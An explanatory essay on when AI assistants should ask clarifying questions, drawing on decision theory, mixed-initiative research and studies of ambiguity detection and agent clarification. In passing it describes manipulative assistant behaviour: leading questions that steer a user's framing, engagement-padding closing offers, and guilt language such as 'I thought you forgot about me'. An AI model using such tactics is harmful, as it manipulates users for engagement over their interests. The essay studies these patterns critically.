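# When AI assistants should ask follow-up questions

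## The kinds of question an assistant asks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually answer a user's request, and often they also ask something. A *follow-up question* is any question the assistant asks in response to what the user wrote. Some of these questions clarify an unclear request, while others only keep the conversation going.

Suppose a user says they are unhappy that their manager has brought a project deadline forward by two weeks, and asks for help with an email to her. An assistant could reply in any of these ways.

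| Kind of reply | What the assistant writes | If the user ignores the question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | A finished email that politely asks for the old deadline back | There is no question to ignore |
| Clarifying question | "Do you want the old deadline back, or more help to meet the new one?" | There is no email yet, or the assistant has to guess |
| Question about format | "Should it be short and casual, or longer and formal?" | The assistant picks a usual style |
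| Closing offer | A finished email, then "Would you like me to write a firmer version too?" | The user already has the email |
| Reflective question | "What reasons might she have had for moving the date?" | The user can still get an email, based on their first view of the matter |
| Leading question | "Isn't it time you stood up to a manager who ignores your workload?" | The claim about the manager stays in the conversation |

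Several of these categories come from *What Makes a Question Curious?*, a University of Michigan study by Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), where some of them have different names.

### What each reply gains and costs

The direct answer is the quickest, and for an email it is often the right choice. But the user made an *ambiguous request*, one that has several reasonable readings or lacks a detail that changes the right answer. The assistant assumed that the user wants the old date back and didn't say so. If the user wanted a colleague's help instead, they have to read the draft, notice that it argues for the wrong thing, and write again. Ambiguity is easier to miss in a question that looks complete. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the examples "Who was the president?", which lacks a year, and "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of several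 film versions.

A *clarifying question* is one the assistant needs answered in order to know what the user is asking for. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on search through dialogue, collects examples that people asked on question-and-answer websites, such as "What OS are you using?" and "What is the reason you want a drip pan?" Such questions delay the user's answer, take some thought, and sometimes require the user to disclose personal information. According to the survey, knowing a person's age or gender may help a system answer better, but the person may not know why the information is needed or what happens if they decline to give it.

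*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured a less obvious drawback of clarifying questions in an experiment. It gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a group dinner. Half received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two clarifying questions, then received a recommendation that followed their stated preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief. For instance, the brief required a lock to be in place within a week, but the recommended one would take two.

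The people who answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also read faster, and perhaps less carefully, averaging 55 seconds per recommendation against 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, against 39%. Some extra acceptance is reasonable because those recommendations suited their tastes better, although a better fit doesn't correct an error such as a missed deadline. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of the better fit. Within the group that answered questions, people accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. A user who has just explained to an assistant that they need extra help may similarly skim past a draft email that gets the new deadline wrong.

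A format question is about the form of the result rather than its content. The assistant can usually choose a sensible default that the user can easily correct afterwards, so it is rarely worth waiting for an answer. When the format is the main thing in doubt, however, the question is a clarifying one. For example, "something for Monday's meeting" could mean slides or a speech.

A *closing offer* comes at the end of a reply and proposes further work. *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search* (2022) separates two kinds of system initiative, eliciting information to understand the user's current need and making suggestions that would alter the user's objective. Clarifying questions elicit information, while the offer of a firmer email is a suggestion that alters the objective, because the user wanted one email and now has to consider a second.

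There is a decent case for such offers. Shape of AI's *Follow up*, a guide for interface designers, recommends "conversation extenders" and "action nudges" alongside clarifying questions, arguing that users seldom get a great result from their first prompt. Even *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, grants that the habit may help less experienced people who don't know how to respond. But each offer gives the user another sentence to read and a small decision to make, and some users find it more of a burden than that. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* compares ignoring the closing question to reading a friend's message and not replying, while acknowledging that ChatGPT is a machine.

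Some researchers are suspicious of closing offers, where the assistant ends a response by offering to do more, because each accepted offer gets the company that runs the assistant another message. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studies dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into things they did not set out to do. It calls offers such as "Would you like me to rewrite the full function for you?" "interaction padding". That label seems too harsh for every closing offer. For example, an offer to help a user prepare for a manager's likely objections could spare them a difficult conversation.

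A *reflective question* invites the user to examine an assumption, a reason or an alternative. The answer gives the assistant little that it needs for the draft, but the question may help the user, who might realise that the manager was probably passing on a client's date and that the email should ask about that. Answering takes effort and delays a user who simply wanted the email sent. Reflective questions can be very narrow. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an assistant for people facing big decisions, and the instructions for its baseline version allow one short question per turn, which must be neutral, "non-leading" and free of new viewpoints.

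A *leading question* breaks those rules because its wording suggests an answer or assumes a disputed point, in this case that the manager ignores the user's workload. A user who types "yes, I suppose so" has agreed to a tougher email and also accepted a *frame*, the description of a situation that a conversation takes for granted, including what the problem is and what counts as an answer. The question has changed the problem from a deadline to the manager's character, so a polite request for two more weeks no longer looks like a solution. The assistant seems to gain nothing from this, except perhaps the user's approval for taking their side.

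Even fair questions frame the user's choice. The clarifying question in the table offers two goals but leaves out a third, talking to the manager in person instead of emailing.

A single question can also be of two kinds. "Would you like me to write a firmer version too?" is a closing offer, but it is also slightly leading, because "firmer" implies that the first draft was too soft. "What reasons might she have had?" prompts reflection, and the answer could also change the email. A question's kind can also depend on when the assistant asks it. Shape of AI lists "Should I expand on budget trade-offs or only summarize the budget overall?" as an offer to go deeper, but the same words would be a clarifying question if the assistant had not yet written a summary.

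An assistant can ask a question without using a question mark. When it says "If you want, I can make it firmer", it is offering to do more work and waiting for the user to agree. OpenAI appears to see "If you want…" as a way to keep users talking. TechRound's *chatgpt has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that the company's notes on a March 2026 update to its GPT-5.3 model listed the phrase next to "You'll never believe…" among the "teaser-style" phrases it meant to reduce.

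### Who steers the conversation

Each of these replies involves a choice about *conversational initiative*, meaning whether the user or the assistant steers the next step of the conversation. Designers of older machines mostly made this choice in advance. A telephone system leads callers through a fixed tree of questions, while a search engine leaves the initiative to the user, who submits a query and gets a page of results.

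Researchers have explored arrangements in between, under the name "mixed initiative", since the 1980s. *Exploiting Simulated User Feedback for Conversational Search* (2023) describes a mixed-initiative search system as one that can prompt the user with questions or suggestions at any point. Filip Radlinski and Nick Craswell included mixed initiative among five properties that a search system needs to be "conversational", as *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (2021) reports. Early attempts at such systems include LookOut, a research prototype that helped with scheduling in Microsoft Outlook, and Clippit, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office. Eric Horvitz, who described LookOut in 1999, published twelve principles for such systems. One is that designers should weigh benefits, drawbacks and uncertainty before the system acts. *Conversational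 Information Seeking* warns that a system that starts a conversation at the wrong moment can annoy people and damage their trust.

The same survey describes four levels of mixed initiative that James Allen and colleagues defined in 1999. Clarifying questions fit the level they called subdialogue initiation, in which the system takes control, asks one or more questions, and gives control back once the issue is settled. People commonly do this too. In a study of people planning together, clarification accounted for 27% of mixed-initiative interactions, more than any other type.

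A closing offer returns control to the user in a weaker sense, because the assistant has already suggested a next step. The user can write anything, but "yes" is the easiest reply.

Well before ChatGPT, designers misjudged how many questions a system should ask. *An Analysis of Mixed Initiative and Collaboration in Information-Seeking Dialogues* (2020) cites evaluations in which chit-chat systems took control of the conversation by asking too many questions and ignoring the user's initiative. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) warns that asking too many or too few questions can make a dialogue ineffective and unnatural.

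### Where the habit comes from, and how researchers study it

Much of how an assistant responds comes from *preference training*, in which a company adjusts a model to favor replies that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. In a simple version, raters compare two replies to the same request, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Su and Cardie suspect that this teaches models not to express uncertainty, because raters reward replies that look helpful. Raters would then prefer a finished email to a question about it. Su and Cardie offer this as an explanation for what they observed, but their experiments did not test it.

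Companies and developers can also use a *system prompt* to tell an assistant how to behave. This is a set of instructions that they place before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It could include a rule to ask only one question per turn, like the one for the Reflecti-Mate assistant, or a rule against closing offers.

Questions are hard to study because their value only becomes clear after the user replies. Many researchers therefore use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user, so that they can generate and score the later turns of a conversation. Simulated users are cheap to run, but their patient replies make them less useful for measuring whether a question would irritate a real person.

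Researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels or grades another model's output, to sort thousands of replies. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes instructions for a judge to look for tactics that extend a conversation, or encourage return visits, beyond what the user asked for. These tactics include cliffhangers and guilt language such as "I thought you forgot about me".

Such tactics serve *engagement*, meaning how much and how long people use a product. Companies can measure it by number of messages, session length or return visits. Engagement can rise because an assistant is useful or because every reply ends in a question, so on its own it is weak evidence that users are better off.

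### Two opposite complaints

A common complaint is that assistants guess when they should ask. Su and Cardie tested this on ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60–80% of the time, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When told to answer the questions, the models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of replies. Even the Claude models, which asked the most, included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. An instruction to answer does little to encourage questions, and the models were of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, well behind today's. Still, most of them recognised ambiguity far more often than they asked about it.

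The other complaint is that assistants keep asking questions when they should stop. The TechRadar writer found a ChatGPT setting for follow-up suggestions and turned it off, but this didn't work at first. A high school teacher who uses ChatGPT for lesson planning and everyday conversation complained to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, a newer model than the one the company adjusted in March. The teacher's forum post, *Serious Report*, describes "forced follow-up suggestions" as disruptive enough to interfere with normal use. These few complaints don't show how many users mind.

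Both complaints can apply to a single reply. An assistant may write the email without finding out what the user wants from the manager, and then ask whether to make it firmer.

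## When a question is worth the interruption

A clarifying question is worth asking when the user's answer is likely to improve the reply by more than the question costs. The *value of asking* is that expected improvement, before subtracting the cost. To work it out, compare the best reply the assistant could give now with the best reply it could give after hearing the answer. The assistant can't know in advance what the user will say, so it averages over the possible answers, giving the likelier ones more weight:

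Value of asking = Σₐ P(a) · maxₓ U(x, a) − maxₓ Σₐ P(a) · U(x, a)

Here *a* is an answer the user might give, P(a) is its probability, *x* is a possible reply from the assistant, and U(x, a) is the value of that reply to a user who gives that answer. In the term before the minus sign, the assistant can pick the best reply for each answer, while in the term after it, the assistant must pick one reply to cover them all. The assistant should ask if the difference is greater than the burden of asking, which includes the user's time and effort, the delay, and any reluctance to disclose something personal.

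The formula comes from value-of-information theory, the part of decision theory about how much it is worth to learn something before making a choice. When an answer would remove all the relevant doubt, its value is called the expected value of perfect information. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) takes this idea from a 1970 paper by Mordecai Avriel and A. C. Williams and applies it to clarifying questions.

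If the assistant would write the same reply whatever the user said, the value of asking is zero. It is never negative, because the assistant could always ignore the answer. This assumes that the question has no other effects, but the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that it can, since people who had answered questions accepted more faulty recommendations. Such an effect should be weighed against the value of asking. The formula also barely applies to reflective questions, which may help the user think even if the reply stays the same.

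### A worked example

Suppose a user wants an email to a manager who moved a deadline earlier. There is a 70% chance that they want the old deadline back and a 30% chance that they want help meeting the new one. An email that makes the right request is worth 10 to them. One that makes the wrong request is worth 2, because they can reuse some of the wording.

If the assistant guesses the likelier reading, the expected result is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it asks first and the user's answer resolves the ambiguity, the result is 10. Asking adds 2.4, so it is worthwhile if the burden on the user is less than that. With two readings, a quicker way to get the same figure is to multiply the chance of guessing wrong by the value a wrong guess loses (0.3 × 8).

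The table changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Best expected result without asking | Asking pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| The assistant sends the email itself, and sending the wrong one is irreversible and worth −50 | −8 from guessing, or 0 from doing nothing | 18 compared with guessing, 10 compared with doing nothing |
| The user can repair a wrong email at a cost of r | 10 − 0.3r | 0.3r |
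| The assistant writes both emails, at an extra cost of 1 | 9 | 1 |

When a mistake is irreversible, even a small doubt can justify a question. In the original example, an assistant that is 95% sure which email the user wants would gain only 0.4 by asking. If it is about to send the email, and sending the wrong one has a value of −50, it would gain 3.

An assistant has more reason to guess when the user can correct a wrong draft. The user can write "no, I'm fine with the new date", which takes about as much effort as answering a question would have. If the two take equal effort, asking can't save the user any effort in this example, because the user would have to answer the question every time but correct the draft only 30% of the time.

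But users can only repair mistakes they notice. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, even people who got their recommendations immediately accepted 39% of the faulty ones unchanged. Suppose this user would also miss 39% of wrong drafts, and that fixing one of the others counts as a loss of 1. The value of asking is then 0.3 × (0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 8), or about 1.1. If the user noticed every mistake, it would be 0.3.

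Writing both emails is better than guessing here, so asking a question is the best option only if the interruption reduces the value by less than 1. If the assistant were 90% sure of its guess, however, guessing would be worth 9.2 and the second email would waste the user's time.

A question can also fail to get a useful answer. If a quarter of users would reply "not sure", the value of asking falls from 2.4 to 1.8.

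### Horvitz's two thresholds

An assistant will rarely have numbers this exact, and it may not need them. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed that the calculation can be reduced to two thresholds, which a designer or a user can set directly. One of its twelve principles is that a system should use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, while considering how much a needless question would bother the user.

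His scheduling prototype, LookOut, read each email that the user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The expected utility of acting was

p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, not wanted),

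where p is the probability that the user wants the service and u is the utility of each outcome. Doing nothing and asking have formulas of the same form. An unwanted question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action, while a wanted action is usually better without a question first. Asking is therefore best in the middle, when p is neither low nor high.

As an invented example, suppose that acting has a utility of 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if they don't. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 1 in the same two cases, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.7. The system should then do nothing when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is below 0.33, ask when p is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when it is higher. Now suppose that the user is concentrating on something else, so an unwanted question is worth only 0.4, and nothing else changes. The range for asking shrinks to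 between 0.5 and 0.67. If an unwanted question is worth only 0.2, the system should never ask.

Timing also affects how disruptive a question is. Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before turning to their calendar, and found that the time increased with the length of the message, up to a point. LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If the user didn't respond, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Timing is easier for a chat assistant, because the user has just written to it and is probably waiting for the reply.

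### Choosing between questions

Even when a question is worthwhile, the assistant has to choose which one to ask. Rao and Daumé give the example of someone on a forum who needs help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question, because the person can probably answer it and the answer will matter. The make of their wifi card is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they are running one exact version is too specific, because a "no" would rule out only that version.

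Rao and Daumé scored each question by how useful the post would be with each possible answer added, averaged over the answers:

EVPI(q | p) = Σₐ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a)

In their notation, p is the post and q is the question. Unlike the formula at the start of this section, theirs doesn't subtract the value of the post as it stands, but this doesn't change the ranking because that value is the same for every question. Their formula also leaves out the downside of asking, so it can identify the best question in a list but not whether any of them is worth asking.

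To estimate the two terms, the researchers trained neural networks on 77,097 posts from three technical question-and-answer sites, each with a clarifying question and its answer. Because nobody had measured how useful the answers were, they trained the usefulness network to recognize the question and answer that had actually followed each post. The network therefore learned what people tend to ask, which is only a rough guide to what helps. The researchers estimated that about 9% of the original questions, such as "are you seriously asking this question?", were not useful.

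The researchers then hired ten experts to judge candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts and ten candidates per post. The system's first choice matched at least one expert's favorite 27.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for random choice and 25.2% for a similar neural network without the expected-value calculation. When the researchers removed the original question from the candidates, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant, so the expected-value calculation seems to have helped a little. The experts seldom agreed on the best question but usually considered each other's choice reasonable, which suggests that avoiding useless questions matters more than finding the best one.

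### Alternatives to asking

An assistant can often get most of the benefit of a question without interrupting the user. The easiest way is to state an assumption and proceed, with a sentence such as "I've assumed you want the original deadline back." The user has one more sentence to read, but is much more likely to notice a wrong guess and can correct it in a few words. In the worked example, most of the case for asking is that mistakes take effort to fix and may go unnoticed, and stating the assumption reduces both problems.

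The assistant can also look up the missing fact. For example, it may find the new date in the user's calendar or the manager's message. The user has to wait briefly for a search, but it takes them no effort, so it is usually better than asking a question they would have to answer by looking in the same place. However, the assistant can't look up what the user wants if they haven't written it down.

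The assistant can also do a less precise version of the task. When LookOut detected that an email was about a meeting but couldn't identify the day, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, because the user then has less to undo.

Finally, the assistant can answer every interpretation of an ambiguous request. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model, IntentRL, to do this. One of their examples is the film database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget." The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. IntentRL writes out up to five interpretations, each with its own database query, and the user can choose the one they meant.

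They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favors the ones that score well. For an ambiguous request, the score was the share of valid answers the model covered. For a clear request, it depended on how many of the model's answers were right, so unnecessary interpretations lowered it. The training examples needed only lists of valid answers, which are easier to collect than written interpretations or clarifying questions.

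This training worked much better than instructions alone. IntentRL covered every valid reading for 74% of the ambiguous requests in Ambrosia, a collection of database requests. Before the training, the same small model did so for 4% when Saparina and Lapata told it to look for several readings. With the same instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 16% at its highest reasoning setting and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 14.5%, although both companies have since released stronger models. On questions about short passages of text, the training raised full coverage from 45.5% to 61%. The model trained on Ambrosia also covered every reading for 49% of the requests in another database collection that it was not trained on.

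Human judges checked a sample of the ambiguous cases and found that about 90% of the interpretations explained the answers next to them. Users rely on the interpretation to choose an answer, since a database query is hard to judge on its own.

However, the model also gave extra answers to clear questions. On the clear questions about passages, only 41% of its answers matched the correct one. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving extra interpretations is better than silently committing to a wrong one. This may not hold for everyday requests, where many users would be reading alternatives they didn't need.

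The researchers also compared IntentRL with a system that asked an open-ended clarifying question first. At its best, that system covered every reading for 63% of the ambiguous database requests, 11 percentage points less than answering all the readings at once. This is weak evidence against asking. The researchers had not trained any of the models to write clarifying questions, and some failures occurred because the simulated user who supplied the answers missed a possible one. The comparison also didn't measure how much effort either method would require from a person.

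An assistant can't always cover every reading of a question. About 7% of the questions in AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, have more than five readings, and at least one has 41. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may suit such cases better. Covering every reading is often impossible when the assistant acts for the user. For example, it can draft two emails to the manager, but it shouldn't send both.

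### How a system estimates what the user meant

The worked example assumed probabilities of 70% and 30%, but a real assistant has to estimate them. One way is to ask the model whether the request is ambiguous, but Su and Cardie found that models also flag many clear requests as ambiguous.

Another way to detect ambiguity is to generate several answers and see if they agree. This can fail if a model keeps settling on the same reading. Saparina and Lapata had their starting model answer each ambiguous database request ten times, and the ten answers never covered all of a request's valid readings. A system that relied on disagreement between those answers would have missed much of the ambiguity.

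Different models may disagree where one model repeats itself. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, had five models answer each request, grouped the answers by meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups:

E = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Entropy is zero when all five answers agree, and it rises as they spread over more groups. The system judged that a request needed clarification if the entropy was at least 0.45. With natural logarithms, a four-to-one split gives 0.50, so one model giving a different answer was enough to reach the threshold.

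The system wrote three candidate questions, simulated a user's answer to each, and had the five models answer the request again with that information. It chose the question whose simulated answer reduced entropy the most. This resembles the value-of-asking formula, except that it measures agreement between models instead of value to the user.

Yang and colleagues describe two ways in which entropy misleads. Models can agree even though essential information is missing. Asked to recommend some coffee shops, all five models might name the same famous chains, even though the user needs recommendations for a particular city. Models can also disagree about a request that needs no clarification. Five suggestions for a cat's name will probably all be different, and the user may be happy with any of them.

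For this reason a separate model also judged whether each request was complete, and another settled any conflict. Yang and colleagues used the resulting labels to train a single model, so that an assistant would not need to run five other models each time. On CLAMBER, a broad test of ambiguity, a model trained on entropy alone was right about whether to ask 49% of the time, and one trained on the separate judge alone was right 51% of the time, both close to chance. Combining the two signals raised this to 62%, and further training raised it to 65%. That was the best result of any system they tested, but the model still made the wrong decision on about one request in three.

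More accurate estimates would not be enough, because entropy does not measure the stakes. If a request is 95% likely to mean one thing and 5% likely to mean another, its entropy is about 0.20, well below the threshold. But if the assistant is about to send an email that can't be recalled, the value of asking is 3 in the worked example. An even split between two equally acceptable gift ideas has a higher entropy, 0.69, but asking may be worth nothing.

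There is also some disagreement about what a system should estimate. For *AmbigQA*-style questions, researchers usually count all the valid answers that exist. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that a system should count only the valid answers the model knows. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model should ask which film the user means if it knows both answers, but has no need to if it knows only one.

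CircleClar first has the model list possible answers to a question several times. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, for example by adding the year of the film. The model then answers each rewritten question several times, and CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. If no answers remain, the model should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if more than one remains, it should ask a follow-up question.

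Tang and colleagues found that most earlier methods detected this kind of ambiguity little better than chance. CircleClar was the most accurate overall at detecting it and at choosing whether to answer, ask or decline. Putting the same rule in the model's instructions, without building the list of answers, made little consistent difference. But the lists were often wrong. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar recovered exactly the right set of answers for only 20% of 1,000 AmbigQA questions, although errors in AmbigQA account for some of the misses. CircleClar can also keep a false answer if the model repeats it consistently.

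The rule itself is open to question. If the model knows only the 2016 cast, its answer doesn't help a user who meant the 1967 film. The model may still know that there are two films, and could then say which one it is answering for or search for the other. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognize but not answer. The measure is also less relevant to a request like the email, where the model can write either version but doesn't know enough about the user.

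### Agents on long tasks

An *agent* is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. It may work for hours without supervision, so a wrong guess can waste hours of work. But stopping to ask a question can leave the agent idle until someone answers.

Suppose a task takes four hours, and there is a 30% chance that the agent has misunderstood it and all the work will be useless. Guessing wastes 1.2 hours on average. If the user is at their desk and replies within five minutes, the agent should ask. If the user has gone home and will reply in 14 hours, the agent does better to start on its best guess, or on any parts that don't depend on the answer, and have the question ready for their return. Asking early saves more time. Three hours into the task, a question can save only the last hour of work, so the average saving falls from 1.2 hours to 0.3.

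Asking early can also reveal a lot. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between clients and freelancers on the job site Upwork. An average of 69% of the requirements that were missing from the client's first request and came up later did so in the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that asks all its questions at the start might miss some of the rest.

Li and colleagues used these jobs, each of which had paid at least $4,000, to build 100 software projects with incomplete instructions. An agent could question a simulated client for any number of rounds, but only before it began writing the software. A project counted as a success only if it passed every test. Two of the nine models also attempted the projects without asking questions, and again with the complete requirements from the start.

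| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 43 percentage points. If a finished project is worth $4,000 and a failed one is worth nothing, asking adds an expected $1,720 per project, far more than a few questions are likely to cost the client.

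The true gain is probably smaller, because the tests required specific ways of starting the program and specific input and output formats. The agent could learn some of these details only from the client, and without them a usable program could fail. A real client might have accepted that program or asked for a small change. The simulated client also answered every question patiently, and Li and colleagues did not penalize questions when calculating the success rate. By contrast, *Asking What Matters* (2026), another project on clarification in software work, aims to reduce the burden on the user.

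The study also doesn't show that agents would ask unprompted, because their instructions required them to clarify the critical details. Even then, both models did far worse than with complete requirements. They never asked about some of the details they missed, and they occasionally misunderstood an answer. When the researchers quizzed the agents afterwards, the agents gave wrong answers about between 3% and 6% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, across the nine models. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, completed 67% of the projects after asking questions.

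Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This roughly matches the formula, since a complex task leaves more to misunderstand and more work to lose. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and gives it written guidance on "acting versus clarifying".

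How often an assistant asks questions doesn't show that they were the right ones. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Checking whether a question was worth asking would require knowing what would have happened if Claude had carried on.

Claude itself sorted its reasons for stopping, so the percentages are approximate. When Claude stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 12% of the time it was to ask for passwords or other access, which it may have had no way to get by itself. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of the time). A timely question might have prevented some of those interruptions, but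 the data can't show how many.

The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, so a wrong guess usually wasted less than a minute of the agent's time. In such cases, it is often reasonable for the agent to guess and let the user correct the result. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, and an early question in one of those could save much more time.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for approval before every action would annoy its users for little benefit, but one that asked only before irreversible ones would rarely interrupt them.

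## How often models ask, and how they differ

A model may fail to ask a clarifying question because it doesn't recognize that a request is ambiguous, or because it recognizes the ambiguity and answers anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026), Su and Cardie tested separately whether models recognize ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They gave each model the same questions twice, once to answer and once to judge as ambiguous or clear, with an explanation. Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked whether each answer included a clarifying question. The last column below shows the results when Su and Cardie repeated the test with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question.

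| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about them when given passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 41% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 49% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 61% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
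| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 63% | 0.3% | 0% |

GPT-4o recognized 80% of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only 0.5%, the widest gap among the models. GPT-4 had the smallest gap, but it recognized only 15% of the ambiguous questions.

However, most of these models may not have known which questions were ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also gave that label to 68% of the clear ones, so its labels barely distinguished the two groups. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but even they applied the label only about 24 percentage points more often to ambiguous questions than to clear ones. The instructions may have contributed, since they counted a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different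 time periods or contexts, and almost any question can be read that way with some effort. If GPT-4.1 asked for clarification every time it labeled a question ambiguous, it would do so for about half of the clear questions too.

The models didn't always ask in the right places either. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it asked about 5.4% of the clear questions, slightly more than its rate for ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less often but more selectively, with 0.2% for clear questions and 2.3% for ambiguous ones. (An appendix lists Claude 4.5 models instead of these two, so there is some doubt about which versions produced the rates.)

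Models also more often pointed out that several people or things share a name, while people more often pointed to unclear scope. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

Most models asked even less when they had the Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suggest that a model treats a supporting passage as a sign that the question is answerable. Consistent with this, GPT-4o called only 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous when it had the passages, down from 80%. They didn't test this explanation directly, though, and some of the decline is desirable, because a passage can resolve a model's uncertainty about a clear question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate for clear questions fell from 5.4% to 0.5%, while its rate for ambiguous ones only halved, so a larger share of its follow-up questions were about ambiguous ones. But a passage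 about *Annie* can't show which film version the user has in mind. An assistant that searches the web before it answers might therefore fail to ask some questions that only the user can answer.

### Models compared with people

People often don't ask about ambiguous wording either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 conversations in which pairs of people built structures in a world like the video game Minecraft. In each pair, an architect who could see the target structure gave instructions, and a builder placed the blocks.

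The conversations included 16 phrases that could refer to more than one place or object, such as "the red end" where a row of red blocks had two ends. The human builders didn't ask about any of them. When Madge and colleagues gave models the conversations up to those points, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the phrases and DeepSeek-R1 8B about three. Llama 2 13B, an older model, asked about none, or up to three when instructions and an example encouraged it to reason first.

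The human builders usually guessed and then checked. In one case, the architect referred to "the previous one", the builder picked the wrong block, and the architect replied "not the one you just placed". The builder fixed it and asked, "like that?" This was sensible because blocks are easy to move and the architect could correct a mistake immediately. When the builders did ask for clarification, it was mostly about details the architect had left out, as in "what color blocks?" They also asked whether a pattern was about to repeat, which could save the architect several instructions.

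The study suggests that a model can find ambiguous wording when told to look for it, and that people ignore much of this wording without much harm. It doesn't show that models are more attentive than people, because the models' instructions said that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the required reply format had a field for one. Also, only one person judged which questions were relevant, and the counts are tiny.

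Besides clarifying ambiguous wording, people ask questions to check that they understand each other, which is part of what researchers call *grounding*. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which one person had the role of an expert, offering emotional support, teaching English, or persuading others to donate to charity. They had GPT-3.5 write its own reply at each of the expert's turns. GPT-4 then labeled three kinds of grounding in the experts' replies and in GPT-3.5's: clarifying questions, acknowledgments such as "I see", and questions that invited the other person to say more.

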